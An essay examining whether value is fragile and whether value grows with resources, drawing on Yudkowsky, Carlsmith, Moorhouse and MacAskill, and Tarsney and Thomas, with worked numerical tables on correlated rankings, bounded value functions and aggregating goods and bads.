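In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. His best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that seeks the feelings of discovering something or helping a friend, without caring whether it really does either. A third mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought that losing any one of these values would make the future worthless, though he added that not every value is this critical.

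He expected people to reply that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. He answered that usefulness explains only a limited amount of exploration. A mind pursuing some goal would try alternatives for as long as doing so helped it reach the goal, then settle on the best one it had found and repeat it. On his account, wanting novelty for its own sake is an accident of how humans evolved.

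The mind that lacks boredom has produced something very like hedonium, and a hedonist could think its future close to ideal. Carlsmith (2024) makes this point about Yudkowsky's examples in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky meant them to show how much human values differ from those of other possible minds, but humans also disagree with each other about them. A decent number of people, including some of Carlsmith's friends, would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or bliss that has no contact with reality.

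Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) gives a statistical explanation of how similar rankings can have different winners. Even when two measures are strongly correlated, the highest scorer on one is seldom the highest scorer on the other. For example, the tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are three above. Most of the ten will be unremarkable in conscientiousness. But about eleven of the 500 should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which makes them richer than a typical member of the ten.

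The effect can be large. If two measures have a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one will on average be only two above on the other. (Lewis gives this figure for an R-squared of 0.5, but the arithmetic is for a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for a quarter of the variance and not half.)

Scott Alexander applied the idea to ethics in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with happiness surveys, in which Scandinavian countries do best when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries do best on positive emotion, and African countries do best on how meaningful people find their lives. Still, everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that people learn the word "happiness" from easy cases like these, which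 don't settle what it means in harder ones.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all oppose stealing from the poor, and each theory seems plausible partly because it fits such cases. But at the extremes, his utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, and his religious believer spends eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

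Alexander himself doubts that correlation is the right model for this divergence. People with the strongest grip still have strong arms, but a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable rather than second best. He instead compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. The same divergence occurs within his own judgement, since he intuitively wants to follow all the lines at once, and every terminus repels him.

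Carlsmith describes a mechanism that could produce such a split. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the version called "extremal Goodhart", two rankings agree over the fairly small range of options that people normally consider, but someone then searches a far larger range for the option that comes top on one ranking. If the two rankings are unrelated outside the normal range, the winner is no better than a random option on the other ranking, and a random arrangement of matter is usually worthless. Carlsmith doesn't present this as a proof, because it still has to be explained when and why the agreement breaks down. But he notes that the argument isn't limited to differences between humans and machines. Classical utilitarians, who count both pleasure and suffering, think in similar ways to negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing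 suffering, and the two groups read the same blogs. Yet he writes that, at the extreme, classical utilitarians seek bliss while negative utilitarians seek nothingness.

### How much is lost when the tails come apart

Suppose Ada and Ben score the same enormous set of options. Each person's scores follow a bell curve, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. Ada picks her one-in-a-million best option, which is 4.75 standard deviations above her average. Ben's expected score for it is 0.9 × 4.75 = 4.28 standard deviations above his average. His own one-in-a-million best would have scored 4.75, so although their top choices differ, he can still expect 90% of his best score.

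Now suppose that the value of an option, to each of them, is the exponential of three times its score. This is the lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 3 from the previous section. Ben's median value for Ada's pick, as a share of his own one-in-a-million best, is then

exp(3 × 0.9 × 4.75) / exp(3 × 4.75) = exp(−3 × 0.1 × 4.75) ≈ 0.24

At a correlation of 0.5, the exponent becomes −3 × 0.5 × 4.75, and the share drops to about 0.08%. The table gives Ben's median share for all three distributions from the previous section.

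| Correlation between Ada's and Ben's scores | Normal | Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | Lognormal, log standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.6% | 95% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 62% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 0 | 58% | 0.9% | under 0.0001% |

If value is normally distributed, Ben keeps more than half the value of his best option even when Ada's values are unrelated to his, because no option is very much better than a typical one. Divergence produces near-zero value only when combined with a fat tail, so premise 2 adds little to the argument unless premise 1 is also true. Nobody has measured the correlation between, say, hedonism and an objective-list theory across the things a future civilisation could build, and the last column shows how much the result depends on it.

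Results also vary widely around the medians. With a correlation of 0.9 and the fattest tail, Ada's pick has a 29% chance of giving Ben more than half of his own best. His average share is still over half, because a few of her picks happen to suit him extremely well.

Ben can also gain a lot while getting only a small share of his best. The pick that gives him under 0.1% of his best is still more than 1,200 times as valuable to him as a typical option. If the correlation is 0.9 and Ada searches for her one-in-a-trillion best instead, Ben's share falls from 24% to 12%, but the new pick is about 470 times as valuable to him as the old one. As long as the correlation stays positive up to the highest values, Ben should want Ada to search harder, even though he gets a smaller share of what he could have had.

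Extremal Goodhart corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where Ada's favourite outcome is equivalent to a random pick by Ben's standards. Alexander's believer does worse than Ben, because the utilitarian's favourite outcome is bad by her standards. No row covers her case, because the table doesn't include outcomes worse than nothing.

### How slight is a slight difference?

Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are all quite specific kinds of slightly different values. This looks like a serious problem for any general claim that value is fragile. Each example completely removes something central, such as consciousness, which is like setting one factor to zero in the product model. We can learn little from these examples about what happens when two people both care about novelty but one cares somewhat more.

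Suppose each parcel of resources can yield either one unit of pleasure or one unit of novelty. Ada thinks a unit of novelty is worth 1.05 units of pleasure, and Ben thinks it is worth 0.95. If each optimises hard, Ada fills the universe with novelty and Ben fills it with pleasure, so their futures have nothing in common. Yet each would value the other's future at about 95% of their own.

Suppose Ada and Ben value every possible option on a common scale, and their values for any option never differ by more than 1% of the value Ben gives his favourite. Ada then values Ben's favourite at least 99% as highly as he does, and she values her own favourite at least as highly as his. Ben's value for her favourite can be lower than hers by at most 1% of the value he gives his own, so her favourite is worth at least 98% as much to him as his own. This holds however hard Ada searches for her best option.

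So value is fragile only if values that look close over familiar options are far apart on some option that one of the parties would choose. Yudkowsky believes this is common. Carlsmith quotes him as claiming that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. That is plausible for random mutations, since changing a random byte in a computer program often breaks it, but the differences between people's values aren't random mutations. People have similar bodies and needs, and much of their upbringing is the same. This may keep their values close even over unfamiliar options, or only over the options they have faced so far, and there is no direct evidence about the rest.

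In a later essay, *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith states the thesis that if any two agents' considered values differ slightly, a future that is ideal for one will by default be quite low in value for the other. He gives several exceptions. If one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants at least one, the first agent's ideal future is also perfect for the second. The reverse is false, so fragility can run in only one direction. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would be comparatively content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. And an agent who cares even a little about how things go by other people's standards might not produce a future that is nearly worthless to them, especially if the agent's other goals take few resources to satisfy.

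Carlsmith also asks how much optimisation it takes for value systems to diverge. Hardly any seems to be needed when the values are as far apart as human values and making paperclips, since even a mild effort to make paperclips produces nothing people care about. People whose values are closer, such as hedonists and preference theorists, or utilitarians who maximise total welfare and those who maximise the average, will often act alike when their range of options is limited. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far that range must widen before they act differently.

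### Disagreement that survives reflection

People haven't thought their present values through very well, and perhaps they would agree if they thought for longer. Carlsmith therefore separates value fragility from the claim that people who differ slightly in their desires and moral convictions will still differ, at least somewhat, after full reflection. Either claim could be true without the other, but other people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to you by default only if both are true. If everyone's reflection led to the same values, the fragility of those values would make no difference. If people ended up with different values that were not fragile, they would be like Ada and Ben with their 95%.

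Carlsmith's best guess is that the extreme form of the claim about reflection is false, because slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. He also would not be surprised to find the futures that other people would consider ideal after reflection "pretty great", though he stresses that he can only imagine them hazily.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful. They don't find today's agreement reassuring, partly because some of it is a response to pressure. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president had a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also haven't done much moral reflection yet. Their views may move apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after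 100 miles. Future people may also alter their own minds or take advice from very different AI systems, which would give their views many more ways to diverge.

Moral progress doesn't persuade them that values will converge either. Attitudes to slavery and to women have improved and have become more alike across countries, but modern people naturally approve of the process that produced their values. The trend might also depend on conditions that won't last. For example, liberal societies may have spread because they do better economically, and that advantage could vanish once human labour has no economic value.

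Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument concerns "free parameters", the many details that an ethical theory must settle before anyone can use it to choose between futures. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. Two people drawing on ordinary human preferences would have to pick the same needle out of an "astronomical haystack". Carlsmith similarly suggests that classical utilitarians might split into camps devoted to hedonium-1, hedonium-2 and so on.

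People who aren't classical utilitarians have more to settle. They need a precise theory of welfare, a list of any goods that aren't part of anyone's welfare, exchange rates between goods, and the exact curve for any good with diminishing returns. Anyone who reflects on their values must also decide how much weight to give their initial intuitions against a theory's simplicity, how to resolve contradictions, and how far they are willing to move from their starting point.

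Some of these parameters aren't free. Once two utilitarians agree on what pleasure is and which physical processes produce it, which brains produce it most efficiently is an engineering question that better information would settle. The other parameters are harder to dismiss, but many different experiences may be almost equally good. Two utilitarians would lose most of what they care about only if they pick different experiences and each thinks the other's pick is worth less than half as much as their own per unit of resources.

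A small difference between two value systems could make each rate the other's preferred outcome far below its own, if the range of possible experiences is wide enough. Suppose that Ada values an experience in proportion to its intensity *i*, while Ben gives extra weight to intense experiences and values them in proportion to *i* to the power 1.2. Producing an experience takes resources in proportion to *i* to the power 1.1. Ada then gets the most value per unit of resources from the mildest experiences, and Ben gets it from the most intense ones. If intensity can vary only tenfold, each thinks the other's choice is worth 79% of the best, so little is at stake in their disagreement. If it can vary a millionfold, each thinks the other's choice is worth only 25%. The exponents are the same in both cases, and nothing in human experience would have forced Ada and Ben to notice how much the difference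 between them mattered. Even 25% is far from zero, though, and with these exponents intensity would have to vary by a factor of 10 to the power 30 before the figure fell to a thousandth.

### The realist hope

The argument from free parameters assumes that nothing outside people's own attitudes settles the parameters. Moral anti-realists hold that no moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Many of them accept some form of subjectivism, the view that what is good relative to a person depends on what that person prefers or would prefer after ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a subjectivist has little reason to expect different people to reach the same preferences through reflection. People might converge if there were one correct way to reflect and they followed it, but subjectivists tend to be suspicious of such an objective standard.

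Moral realists hold that there are such facts, so people who reason well might all discover them. On one such view, goodness is a property of conscious experience, and people having a good experience have direct access to its goodness, which makes them more likely to believe it is good. Ada and Ben could then settle their dispute by trying both kinds of bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views like this have some merit, but they say nobody should be at all confident in them.

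If the value of an experience is evident to whoever has it, aliens and artificial minds could recognise it too. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that broad agreement among very different beings, or almost no agreement among any, is more likely than the common view that humans will agree only with one another. Shared human preferences aren't specific enough to settle the parameters, so if people do converge, it will probably be because of something that would lead other beings to the same values.

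But even if good experiences reveal their value, people may be unable to have the best ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that these might be so alien that nobody could have them and remain human, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be a human without ceasing to be a bat. Feeling convinced by an experience also doesn't show that it is valuable, since a drug can convince people that they are experiencing something of the highest value. If hedonium-1 and hedonium-2 each convince everyone who tries them that nothing could be better, trying both won't settle which is better.

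People might also learn which futures are best and not want them. On "internalist" views, believing that something is good brings some motivation to pursue it, so people who suspect they won't like the answer may prefer not to find out. On "externalist" views, someone can accept the answer and have no motivation to pursue it. In either case, the correct moral view could well seem alien to most people, so Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most would act on it even if moral realism is true. If only a minority did, the outcome would depend partly on what that minority could get from everyone else through trade.

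## Whether value grows in proportion to resources

Ada and Ben would lose much less from their disagreement over the galaxies if neither needed many galaxies. Suppose value levels off once a future contains enough good. Ada could then get nearly everything she wants from one galaxy and leave the other 20 billion to Ben. Premise 3 rules this out because it makes each additional galaxy worth as much as the first.

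### Linear and bounded views

Let *r* be the number of star systems that a civilisation puts to good use, all of them equally well, and let *R* be the number it can reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill put *R* at about 10²², in 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, a future's share of the attainable value is

*v*(*r*) = *r* / *R*

This formula gives the one 20-billionth mentioned earlier for an ideal civilisation that fills a single galaxy.

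On a bounded view, total value cannot rise above some ceiling. A simple formula with a ceiling of 1 is

*v*(*r*) = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

where *h* is the number of star systems at which value gets halfway to the ceiling. The table shows how much of the attainable value a civilisation achieves with different halfway points. (The figures are shares of the value at *R*, so using everything well always gives 100%.)

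| View | One ideal star system | One ideal galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, halfway at one star system | 50% | over 99.999999% |
| Bounded, halfway at one galaxy | 1 in 500 billion | 50% |
| Bounded, halfway at all reachable star systems | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Linear | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 20 billion |

A ceiling on value matters in practice only if a civilisation can get near it. If reaching half the ceiling would take all the resources in the reachable universe, the results are within a factor of two of those where value grows linearly with resources.

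A low ceiling also makes premise 1 much less important. Suppose a civilisation fills one galaxy with goods that are a millionth as value-efficient as the best. Those goods are worth as much as 500,000 ideal star systems, so in the top row the civilisation still achieves 99.9998% of the attainable value. On the linear view it achieves 1 part in 2 × 10¹⁶. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that under a ceiling, getting things right only rarely can also be enough.

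A view is "fussy" if futures that are mostly great by its standards are very unlikely (say, under 1%), assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome as such. The more likely those futures are, the more "easygoing" the view. Linear views are fussy about both scale and use because, by their standards, a mostly-great future must use most of the reachable resources and use them in almost exactly the best way.

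Value could also grow faster than resources, or grow ever more slowly without reaching a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside the faster-growing views because they are even fussier than linear ones, and would make a high risk of extinction worth taking for the chance to settle space slightly sooner. They reject the slower-growing unbounded views because these have nearly all the problems of views with a ceiling and still make it worth gambling on small chances of enormous value. That may be right, but some of these slower-growing views are fairly easygoing. If value grows with the logarithm of resources (*v* = ln(1 + *r*) / ln(1 + *R*)), one galaxy's resources yield 53% of the attainable value and one star system's yield 1.4%.

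Even on a linear view, extra resources might matter less and less in practice. A footnote in MacAskill's collection describes a classical utilitarian civilisation that tries to maximise its chance of producing infinite value. It would first try the methods most likely to work, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance. According to the footnote, the view would still be fussy, because such a future would have to be optimised for something very specific and unusual.

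### The case for a ceiling

The main argument for a ceiling on value is the intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a small chance of the best future. If value grows linearly with resources, this utopia is worth at most 1/10²² as much as the best future, because it occupies only one star system. In one example of a small chance, a fair coin that nobody chose to toss leads to the best future if it lands heads 73 times in a row, and otherwise humanity goes extinct. The chance of 73 heads is slightly better than 1 in 10²², so on the linear view this prospect is better than the guaranteed utopia.

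Moorhouse and MacAskill use a less extreme case, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. If value grows linearly with resources, this gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good as the guaranteed utopia. If value has an upper limit of 1 and reaches half of it with the resources of one star system, the gamble is worth 0.00001 and the utopia 0.5.

The objection doesn't depend entirely on long odds. A linear view also implies that a 10% chance of eleven common-sense utopias, with extinction otherwise, is better than one such utopia for certain. Many people who are comfortable with expected-value calculations would balk at that.

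The four conditions behind the scale of value also give a mathematical reason for a ceiling. If value has no upper limit, there could be a gamble with a 1/2 chance of a future worth 2 utopias, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Mixing this gamble with any chance of extinction short of certainty still leaves an infinite expected value. No such mixture is exactly as good as one common-sense utopia, so the continuity condition fails. Anyone who wants the conditions to cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes has reason to accept a ceiling. A defender of the linear view can reply that a finite reachable universe offers no such gambles. That is true, but a theory of value is supposed to cover merely possible outcomes too.

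A ceiling on value also has drawbacks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that every theory of how to weigh such probabilities and values has to accept something unattractive. Suppose that someone has common-sense utopia for certain and can make a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the amount of good by a million but cuts the probability of getting it by 1% of its current level, with extinction otherwise. Each swap looks like an improvement on its own, but after 1,146 of them the chance of getting anything is below 0.001%. To avoid this result, one must either reject one of the swaps or deny that "better than" is transitive.

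A theory with the low ceiling in the top row of the table rejects the second swap. A 99% chance of a million utopias scores 0.98999, while a 98.01% chance of a trillion scores 0.9801, so multiplying the good by a million isn't worth losing about one percentage point of probability. A civilisation with this view that had filled one galaxy would decline to settle the other 20 billion if doing so raised the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 500 billion. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories "timid". People who intuitively prefer common-sense utopia to the coin tosses will probably dislike this result too, though most will find it less repellent than the coin tosses.

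### A ceiling on the value of the universe

In reply to the case for a ceiling on value, Moorhouse and MacAskill first say they think the ceiling most naturally applies to the universe as a whole. The region we can reach may be a very small part of that universe, and other civilisations may have produced vast amounts of good elsewhere. We would then be adding a little to an enormous total. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough interval, so the value we add would be almost exactly proportional to the resources we use well, and the view that value has a ceiling would be as fussy as a linear one.

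The table below tests this using the earlier formula, with the halfway point set at one star system. It shows how much of the value our civilisation could add comes from filling a single galaxy.

| Good elsewhere, measured in ideal galaxies | Share achieved by our one ideal galaxy |
|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 trillion | 1 in 19.8 billion |

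The argument works if there is a great deal of good elsewhere, but an enormous, lifeless universe leaves us in the top row. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer from leading cosmological theories that alien civilisations are very likely, perhaps in regions too far for us ever to observe. The inference is reasonable, but relying on it makes the value of common-sense utopia depend on whether anyone is flourishing in places we will never see. Many people would find this strange, and some would take it as a reason not to apply the ceiling to the universe.

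They add that the universe could be infinite, but this doesn't help their argument. If it contains infinitely much good, its value is already at the ceiling, and nothing that humanity does can change it. The curve is then flat instead of sloping gently upwards. (A linear view has similar trouble, since adding a galaxy to an infinite total leaves the total infinite.)

The result also depends on how the curve levels off. Consider a different bounded formula, in which a universe containing an amount *x* of good is worth 1 − e^(−*x*/*c*), where *c* is a fixed amount. If there is already an amount *b* elsewhere, then adding *r* increases the value of the universe by

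e^(−*b*/*c*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*c*))

The first factor is the same for every future we could create, so it doesn't affect their relative values. If *c* is one star system, common-sense utopia achieves 63% of the value we could add, whether the rest of the universe is empty or full. A smooth curve is close to linear only over intervals that are small compared with the distance over which it bends, and on this curve that distance stays at one star system however large the total gets. So Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that value is linear in practice if the universe's total value has a ceiling does not hold for every smooth curve.

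Few people would adopt this formula, though, because its losses grow exponentially. Against a large background of good, a future in which the bad exceeds the good by ten star systems' worth would be about 22,000 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a 1-in-20,000 chance of such a future would make extinction preferable to an otherwise guaranteed best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim also holds for many gentler curves, including the one in the table.

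### Averages in a large world

Some views put a ceiling on value without adding goods up and capping the total. Average utilitarianism, for example, values a population by its average welfare, which can't exceed the welfare of the best possible life, however many people there are. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that such views also behave like linear ones when enough of the population exists regardless of what we do.

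Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1 each. One option raises all of them to 2. Another leaves them alone and creates any number of new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian always prefers the first option, because no number of new people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. Now suppose the second option creates a trillion people, and there is also a "background population", perhaps of past animals, with an average welfare of 0. This background lowers the average of a small group more than that of a large one. By their formula, creating the trillion becomes the better option once the background exceeds about 3.4 billion.

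In general, they prove that as the background grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up each individual's welfare minus a fixed "critical level". Here that level equals the background's average welfare. If adding one life above it is an improvement, adding a million lives at the same welfare level is a million times as large an improvement.

The background must be large compared with whatever a choice affects, and Tarsney and Thomas point out that more consequential choices leave less of the population in the background. They estimate that about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived in the last 500 million years, assuming that at least 10¹³ were alive at any time and that a tenth died and were replaced each year. But they also report Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10³² century-long human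 lives, which is 200 billion times as many.

Suppose that those animals had an average welfare of about 0 and that everyone in the future has a welfare of 1. An average utilitarian then gives a future with *n* people a value of

*n* / (*n* + 5 × 10²⁰)

This is the earlier bounded formula, with the background population as the halfway point. If we divide Bostrom's 10³² lives evenly among 20 billion galaxies, one galaxy holds 5 × 10²¹ of them and achieves 91% of the attainable value. If there are also 10³² aliens with an average welfare of 0, one galaxy achieves only 1 part in 10 billion of the attainable value. So for a choice about humanity's whole future, Earth's past alone doesn't make the average view linear, and much again depends on aliens. Tarsney and Thomas claim only a *prima facie* case that real backgrounds are large enough for their results to matter.

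They prove a similar result for "variable-value" views, which multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. The theorem guarantees that the result holds if the background is large enough, but they can't say in general how large that is, because the function may level off early or late. The previous section's conclusion also depended on the shape of the curve, but it had no such guarantee.

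### A ceiling on the difference we make

A person can avoid all dependence on aliens by applying the ceiling to the difference humanity makes and ignoring all other value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing views must take this form, and they object that it violates "stochastic dominance". One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

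They take their example from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022). A fair coin determines how good the world will be, and an agent can do nothing, choose *A* or choose *B*. The amount *x* is positive.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *A* | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
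| *B* | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 | 20 + *x* |

Suppose that if an agent does nothing, the world will have a value of 0 or 10, with equal chance. Option *A* adds 10 in either case. Option *B* raises the world at 0 to *x*, which is more than 20, and leaves the world at 10 unchanged. Both options give a half chance of a world at 10, but otherwise *A* gives 20 and *B* gives *x*, so *B* stochastically dominates *A*. An agent that values making a difference of *d* at *d* / (*d* + 10), which is always below 1, still prefers *A*. *A* scores 0.5 for certain, while *B* has a half chance of scoring 0 and a half chance of scoring less than 1, so it averages less than 0.5. This holds even if *x* is a trillion.

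Greaves and colleagues also show what can happen when several agents think this way. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risks are exactly opposed, so if both choose the risky project, one succeeds and the other fails, and together they save four lives for certain and do no harm. But if each is averse enough to risk in the difference he makes himself, both choose the safe project, and they save four lives with some needless harm. Humanity and an alien civilisation could end up in the same position if each put a low ceiling on the value of the difference it makes itself.

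Whether these objections are decisive depends on what the difference-making view is used for. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, because pure benevolence means preferring whatever makes the world better. They don't conclude that the preferences are immoral, and they discuss the possibility that people have them because they want meaningful lives. Premise 3, though, is about how good futures are. If a scale ranks *A* above *B* even when *B* offers at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of goodness, it doesn't measure how good the world is. That seems close to decisive against a ceiling on the difference as an account of terminal value.

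This objection is much less damaging to someone who says they care about humanity's future and not about the total goodness of the universe. Greaves and colleagues allow that benevolence may involve giving extra weight to those near to us. The person could therefore apply a ceiling to how well things go for humanity and its descendants, including anything that would happen to them without our help. Because the ceiling applies to an outcome and not to the difference someone makes, the coin example doesn't show that this view violates dominance with respect to that outcome. The view does give up impartiality, which most writers on the long-term future want to keep.

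The violations also require uncertainty about the rest of the world. If we knew exactly how much good it contained, ranking the differences we make would give the same order as ranking the totals. In the example, the coin determines both what happens anyway and what *B* achieves. Even when the two are independent, a risky option that adds slightly more good on average can dominate a safe one if our uncertainty about the background is large enough and has fat enough tails.

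*Better difference-making views* proposes repairing such views by sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which state of the world. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, *A* gives 10 and 20, and *B* gives 10 and 20 + *x*. *A* then makes differences of 10 and 10, and *B* makes differences of 10 and 10 + *x*, so *B* wins, as it should. The essay also suggests not treating inaction as the default for comparison. It concedes that most of the proposals let the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, and that they could support risky bets even more strongly than simple expected value does. So the dominance objection doesn't apply to every possible view of this kind, but the known repairs have problems of their own.

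Another way to remove the background is to count only what lies in an agent's causal future. Tarsney and Thomas object that making the whole world better is a compelling reason to act, but that it is much harder to see why making only part of it better should count if the whole gets worse.

They also show that the restriction can set people with the same values against each other. Suppose two average utilitarians, Amy and Bill, count only people alive from the time of their own choice onwards. Amy can create a person who lives now at welfare 0 or one who lives later at −1. Bill will later create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Amy creates the earlier person, Bill will ignore that person and choose the one at 6, for an overall average of 3. If she creates the later person, Bill will choose the three people at 5, because they raise the average more, to 3.5. So Amy creates the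 person at −1, even though both she and Bill would have rated the earlier person plus the three at 5 above this outcome.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that even our causal future contains large populations that most choices don't affect, such as nearly all the wild animals of the next century. This is a good reply for a choice between charities but has little force for a choice about what fills 20 billion galaxies.

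### Goods and bads under a ceiling

Even if we set aside the problems with difference-making, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the view is probably still fussy, because real futures also contain bad things. There are two obvious ways to include them. Let *G* and *B* be the amounts of good and bad, and let *f* be the bounded function *f*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + *h*) for positive amounts.

- Separate aggregation applies the ceiling to goods and bads individually and then subtracts: *f*(*G*) − *f*(*B*).
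- Joint aggregation subtracts first and then applies the ceiling: *f*(*G* − *B*).

One option has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. The second is worth *f*(5) under both methods. The first is worth *f*(10) − *f*(1) under separate aggregation and *f*(9) under joint aggregation. With a halfway point of 1, these come to 0.41 and 0.90, while *f*(5) is 0.83, so the second option ranks higher under separate aggregation and the first ranks higher under joint aggregation. The rankings differ only when the halfway point is below 5. Above that, the first option ranks higher under both methods.

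The table applies both methods to larger futures, again with a halfway point of one star system. The last column gives the value under a variable-value view, which is (*G* − *B*) / (*G* + *B* + *h*) if each star system counts as one unit of population.

| Future | Separate | Joint | Average times size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
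| All 10²² star systems, one of them bad | just under 0.5 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| All 10²² star systems, 49% of them bad | about 0 | nearly 1 | 0.02 |
| A million galaxies of good, a million of bad, one common-sense utopia | about 0 | 0.5 | about 0 |

If goods and bads are aggregated separately, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. The same proportion of the world's $400 trillion of wealth is about four millionths of a cent. Such a small amount is enough because the first star system's worth of bads goes halfway to the lower limit, just as the first star system's worth of goods goes halfway to the upper limit. Beyond that, more goods add almost nothing to compensate. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or have no lower limit, an even smaller amount is enough.

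This seems to be a serious problem for separate aggregation. People who think that common-sense utopia is nearly the best possible outcome don't generally think that one terrible star system among 10²² good ones halves the value of everything. A higher ceiling makes the view less sensitive to bad things, but it also lowers the score of common-sense utopia, and a high enough ceiling makes the view linear in practice.

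Joint aggregation avoids this problem but has another, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping" (last row). If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, the future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then makes the whole future mostly great. They find it strange that such a small change in the balance could matter so much.

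Someone who believes that goods cancel bads may not be troubled by scale tipping, since the added utopia is as good for its inhabitants as it would be in an empty universe. Real futures would also almost never be so finely balanced. The fourth row is worse for joint aggregation, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing. If 51% of the reachable universe is wonderful and 49% is terrible, the view counts the future as almost perfect despite torment on a cosmic scale, because the surplus of good is far above the ceiling.

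The variable-value view has neither problem. One bad star system hardly changes the average, a universe that is 49% terrible has an average near zero, and adding a single utopia can't make a balanced future excellent. The view is also easygoing about scale, since one ideal galaxy achieves nearly all of the attainable value. So separate and joint aggregation are not the only options, and low-ceiling views are a somewhat wider class than Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey suggests.

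A drawback of this view is that adding good lives can make things worse. If everyone in one galaxy has a welfare of 1, filling the other galaxies with people at 0.9 lowers the value of the future from about 1 to about 0.9, although nobody is harmed and all the new people have wonderful lives. By Tarsney and Thomas's theorem, the view also becomes linear in a universe with a large enough background population, so it must still be restricted to humanity's part of the universe to stay easygoing.

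All three formulas also need a rule for valuing very bad futures. As written, none can give a value below −1, so a universe of torment counts as hardly worse than a galaxy of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find any such lower limit implausible. Near the limit, separate aggregation would favour adding a vast amount of suffering to gain a little more happiness. Joint aggregation would favour a coin toss between adding a vast amount of suffering and adding just enough happiness to cancel the suffering that already exists.

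If the value of goods has a low ceiling but the badness of bads has no lower limit, extinction looks attractive. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative numbers, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on a view that limits only the good, so a chance of more than about 1 in 10,000 of that future would outweigh an otherwise guaranteed best feasible one. They note that extinction might not look attractive if aliens would settle our part of the universe after us and do worse. A large asymmetry between good and bad also makes extinction look attractive on unbounded views, but a ceiling on goods guarantees that asymmetry as long as suffering can grow without limit.

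Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views make up a small share of the possibilities and are not very plausible themselves. The case against these views has to rest mostly on the second point. One could invent any number of formulas on either side, so the number that lead to an easygoing view is little evidence of whether such a view is right. Someone who finds the 73 coin tosses absurd may reasonably accept that adding good lives sometimes makes a future worse, or that distant aliens don't matter to how well our own future goes. Someone who can't decide has to give some weight to both kinds of view, which requires a way to compare the stakes under each.

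## Valuing goods without seeking the most value

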